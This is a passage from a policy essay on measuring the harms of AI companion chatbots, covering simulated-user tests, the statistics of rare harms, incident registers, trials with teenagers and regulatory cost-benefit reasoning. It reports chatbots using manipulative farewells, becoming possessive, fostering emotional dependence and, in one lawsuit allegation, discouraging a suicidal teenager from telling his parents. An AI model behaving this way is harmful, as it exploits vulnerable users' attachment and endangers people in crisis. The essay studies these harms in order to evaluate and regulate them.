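In its October 2025 account of sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 97% of more than 1,000 tests for emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. In a separate set of replies, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so other experts might well approve of fewer replies than the 97% that complied with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its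 standard tests for future models.

The written rules are fairly general. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets Claude give emotional support but asks it to care whether the person has other sources of support. An October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. This is sensible, but outsiders will find it harder to test whether a model cares about human agency than whether it tells a user not to leave.

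Dependence usually develops over many conversations, so some tests use simulated users. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri has one model play a user over many messages and another score the result. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team developing simulated users to study how unhealthy attachments form. Companies could eventually use such simulations to find dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it.

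Tests with simulated users measure the chatbot's behaviour, not harms to real users such as lost sleep or less contact with family. They can show that a chatbot becomes more possessive after 200 messages, but not whether real people would become more attached to it as a result. Somebody could also come to depend on a chatbot that follows every rule, just because its replies are kind and it is always available.

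A companion can score better on a behaviour test while its users do worse, because toning down an extremely warm companion could make users more attached to it, as described earlier. Tests of a companion's behaviour are good evidence that a company has complied with a rule, but researchers have to measure the effects on users to find out whether the rule helps anybody.

Companies could check whether tests with simulated users predict a chatbot's effects on real users. They could test several versions in simulation, release the same versions to random groups of real users, and see whether the version that did worst in simulation also has the worst effects on people. If the rankings agree over several rounds, companies would have more reason to trust the simulation.

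### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose 2,000 people use a companion for six months in a trial, and none of them has a psychiatric emergency. If each person's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no emergencies is (1 − p)^2000. The highest risk that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from solving

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

On an app with 20 million users, that would be 30,000 people. In real trials, participants also drop out, and researchers can't assume those who left were fine. If the trial excluded people with a history of mental illness, its result doesn't apply to them.

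Trials large enough to detect rare, severe harms are usually impractical. If a chatbot doubled the risk of some harm from 5 to 10 per 100,000 people, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They therefore need usage logs, case reports and incident registers as well as trials to study severe harms.

Case reports show that something terrible happened, but not how often, or whether it would have happened anyway. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If an app had 20 million American users at average risk, about 2,800 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect, so a list of users who died can't show that the app was responsible.

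A conversation can show that a chatbot failed dangerously even if nobody can prove that a better reply would have saved the user. Discouraging a suicidal teenager from telling his parents, as the Raine family alleges a chatbot did, would be such a failure. Most conversations are private, so the Carnegie Mellon team is studying court documents. But these cover only cases brought to court, and complaints give one side's account.

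An incident register would collect reports from families, doctors and companies in one place. Adam's Law requires California's attorney general to set up a public complaint system by 2028, and companies must keep records of certain conversations about self-harm for at least three years. To calculate incident rates, researchers would also need to know how many people used each app, how much they used it and which version they had.

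Researchers can estimate how many cases a register misses by comparing it with an independent source. Suppose the register contains 60 cases and hospital records contain 40, of which 12 are also in the register. The register then contains 12 / 40 = 30% of the hospital cases. If it contains the same share of all cases, the true total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The total would be higher if the most serious cases tended to appear in both sources.

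### Teenagers and people in crisis

The new American laws mostly protect minors, but the main trials studied adults. The California committee cites figures indicating that about half of US teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. Researchers know about these teenagers mainly from surveys and public posts.

The study by Namvarpour and colleagues is a useful guide to what teenagers might struggle with, but it can't show how common those struggles are. The researchers began with 895,600 Reddit posts and kept 3,930 that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model identified 74% of the posts that counted as teenage, and 95% of the posts it labelled teenage were labelled correctly. But nobody verified the posters' ages. The researchers also searched for words linked to attachment and distress, and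 told the model to prioritise quotations about dependence.

In a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and didn't want to talk to real people. This is worrying, but some of them may have been describing a bad week, and others may have avoided people before they used AI.

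Giving teenagers a manipulative companion to study its effects would be wrong, but researchers could recruit teenagers who already use companions and randomly give some of them a safer version a few months early. The others would get it later, and nobody would have a riskier product than before. Requiring a parent's permission would exclude many teenagers who hide their use, and these may be the ones most at risk. Ethics committees can sometimes waive this requirement for low-risk surveys, but should be much more reluctant to waive it for a trial.

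People in crisis pose a similar problem. Researchers could give everyone the usual crisis information and also offer a call from a trained counsellor to a randomly chosen half. This would show whether offering the call helps, without withholding normal care, but not whether the chatbot contributed to the crisis.

### Who runs the studies

Excluding companies from research would be a mistake, because they have the users, the logs and the ability to change the product. But they also have money at stake. In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. A regulator could avoid some of this bias by charging companies a fee and letting an independent body choose the researchers.

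Preregistration, in which researchers publish their choice of main outcome and their analysis plan before seeing the data, matters just as much. If a chatbot has no effect and a team tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Preregistration lets readers see which results the team had planned to look for, while still allowing the team to explore its data. Adam's Law doesn't require companies to preregister their evaluations.

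Its audits won't give outsiders much to check either. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although it can't make payment depend on the result. The attorney general can request the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential, while the public gets a high-level summary. Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably leaves out most dedicated companion apps. Restoring the June draft's provision for researchers would help, as would access to data from companies' A/B tests.

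### Whether to wait for long trials

Supporters of immediate regulation point out that companies released these products without long trials and that children are already using them. A trial that starts in 2027 may report in 2029 on a model that nobody uses any more. Just Security argues that the US should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age. Some rules also don't depend on evidence of lasting harm, such as the rule that a chatbot shouldn't tell a child it is human.

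Opponents answer that a badly designed rule can also do harm, because it might take a source of comfort from isolated people or push them towards apps that ignore the law. The Business Council of New York State warned that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 for a similar reason. A legal limit, such as one hour, may also stay in place even if nobody finds evidence for it.

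How much evidence a rule needs should depend on what it would cost if the worry behind it turned out to be wrong. Suppose a rule brings a net benefit B if the worry is right and a loss C if it is wrong. The rule is worth having if the probability that the worry is right exceeds

C / (B + C)

Banning manipulative farewells would take very little away from users. If B is 10 and C is 1, a probability above 9% is enough to justify the ban, and the experiments described earlier give good reason to think that these tactics work. Barring all minors would take away something that some of them value, so C is larger. If C is 5 and B is still 10, the probability has to exceed 33%. These numbers are invented, but current evidence justifies banning manipulative farewells, while the case for barring all minors is much less clear.

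Legislators can also write laws that produce the missing evidence. They could introduce a rule in randomly chosen counties first, or let a regulator approve tests of different time limits. A clause that ends the rule after four years unless the legislature renews it would give everyone a reason to look at the results.

### A feasible set of studies

The following studies would cover most of the decisions in the first table.

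| Study | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests of farewells and reminders | 63,000 users per version | 8 weeks |
| Trial of three levels of warmth, with a parallel one for sycophancy | 3,200 adults in each trial who already use chatbots for company | 6 months |
| Trial that takes companions away | 1,400 existing users | 2 months |
| Panel survey of teenagers in states with and without new laws | 5,000 people aged 13 to 17 | 2 years, with a survey every 3 months |
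| Incident register linked to usage data | All users of the largest apps | Permanent, with a public review every 2 years |

In the A/B tests, the company would survey users about sleep and time with friends. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 responses per version, so 63,000 users per version would be enough if a tenth replied.

The trials of warmth and sycophancy would each have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between any two levels. That requires about 800 people per level to finish the trial, if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. If a quarter of participants drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 1,070 per level.

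The trial that takes companions away is the one outlined earlier.

If the committee's figures are right, a panel of 5,000 teenagers would include about 1,200 weekly users and 550 daily ones. Researchers would have to start this study before 1 July 2027, when most of California's new rules begin, because a later study could not measure what teenagers' sleep and friendships were like before the rules.
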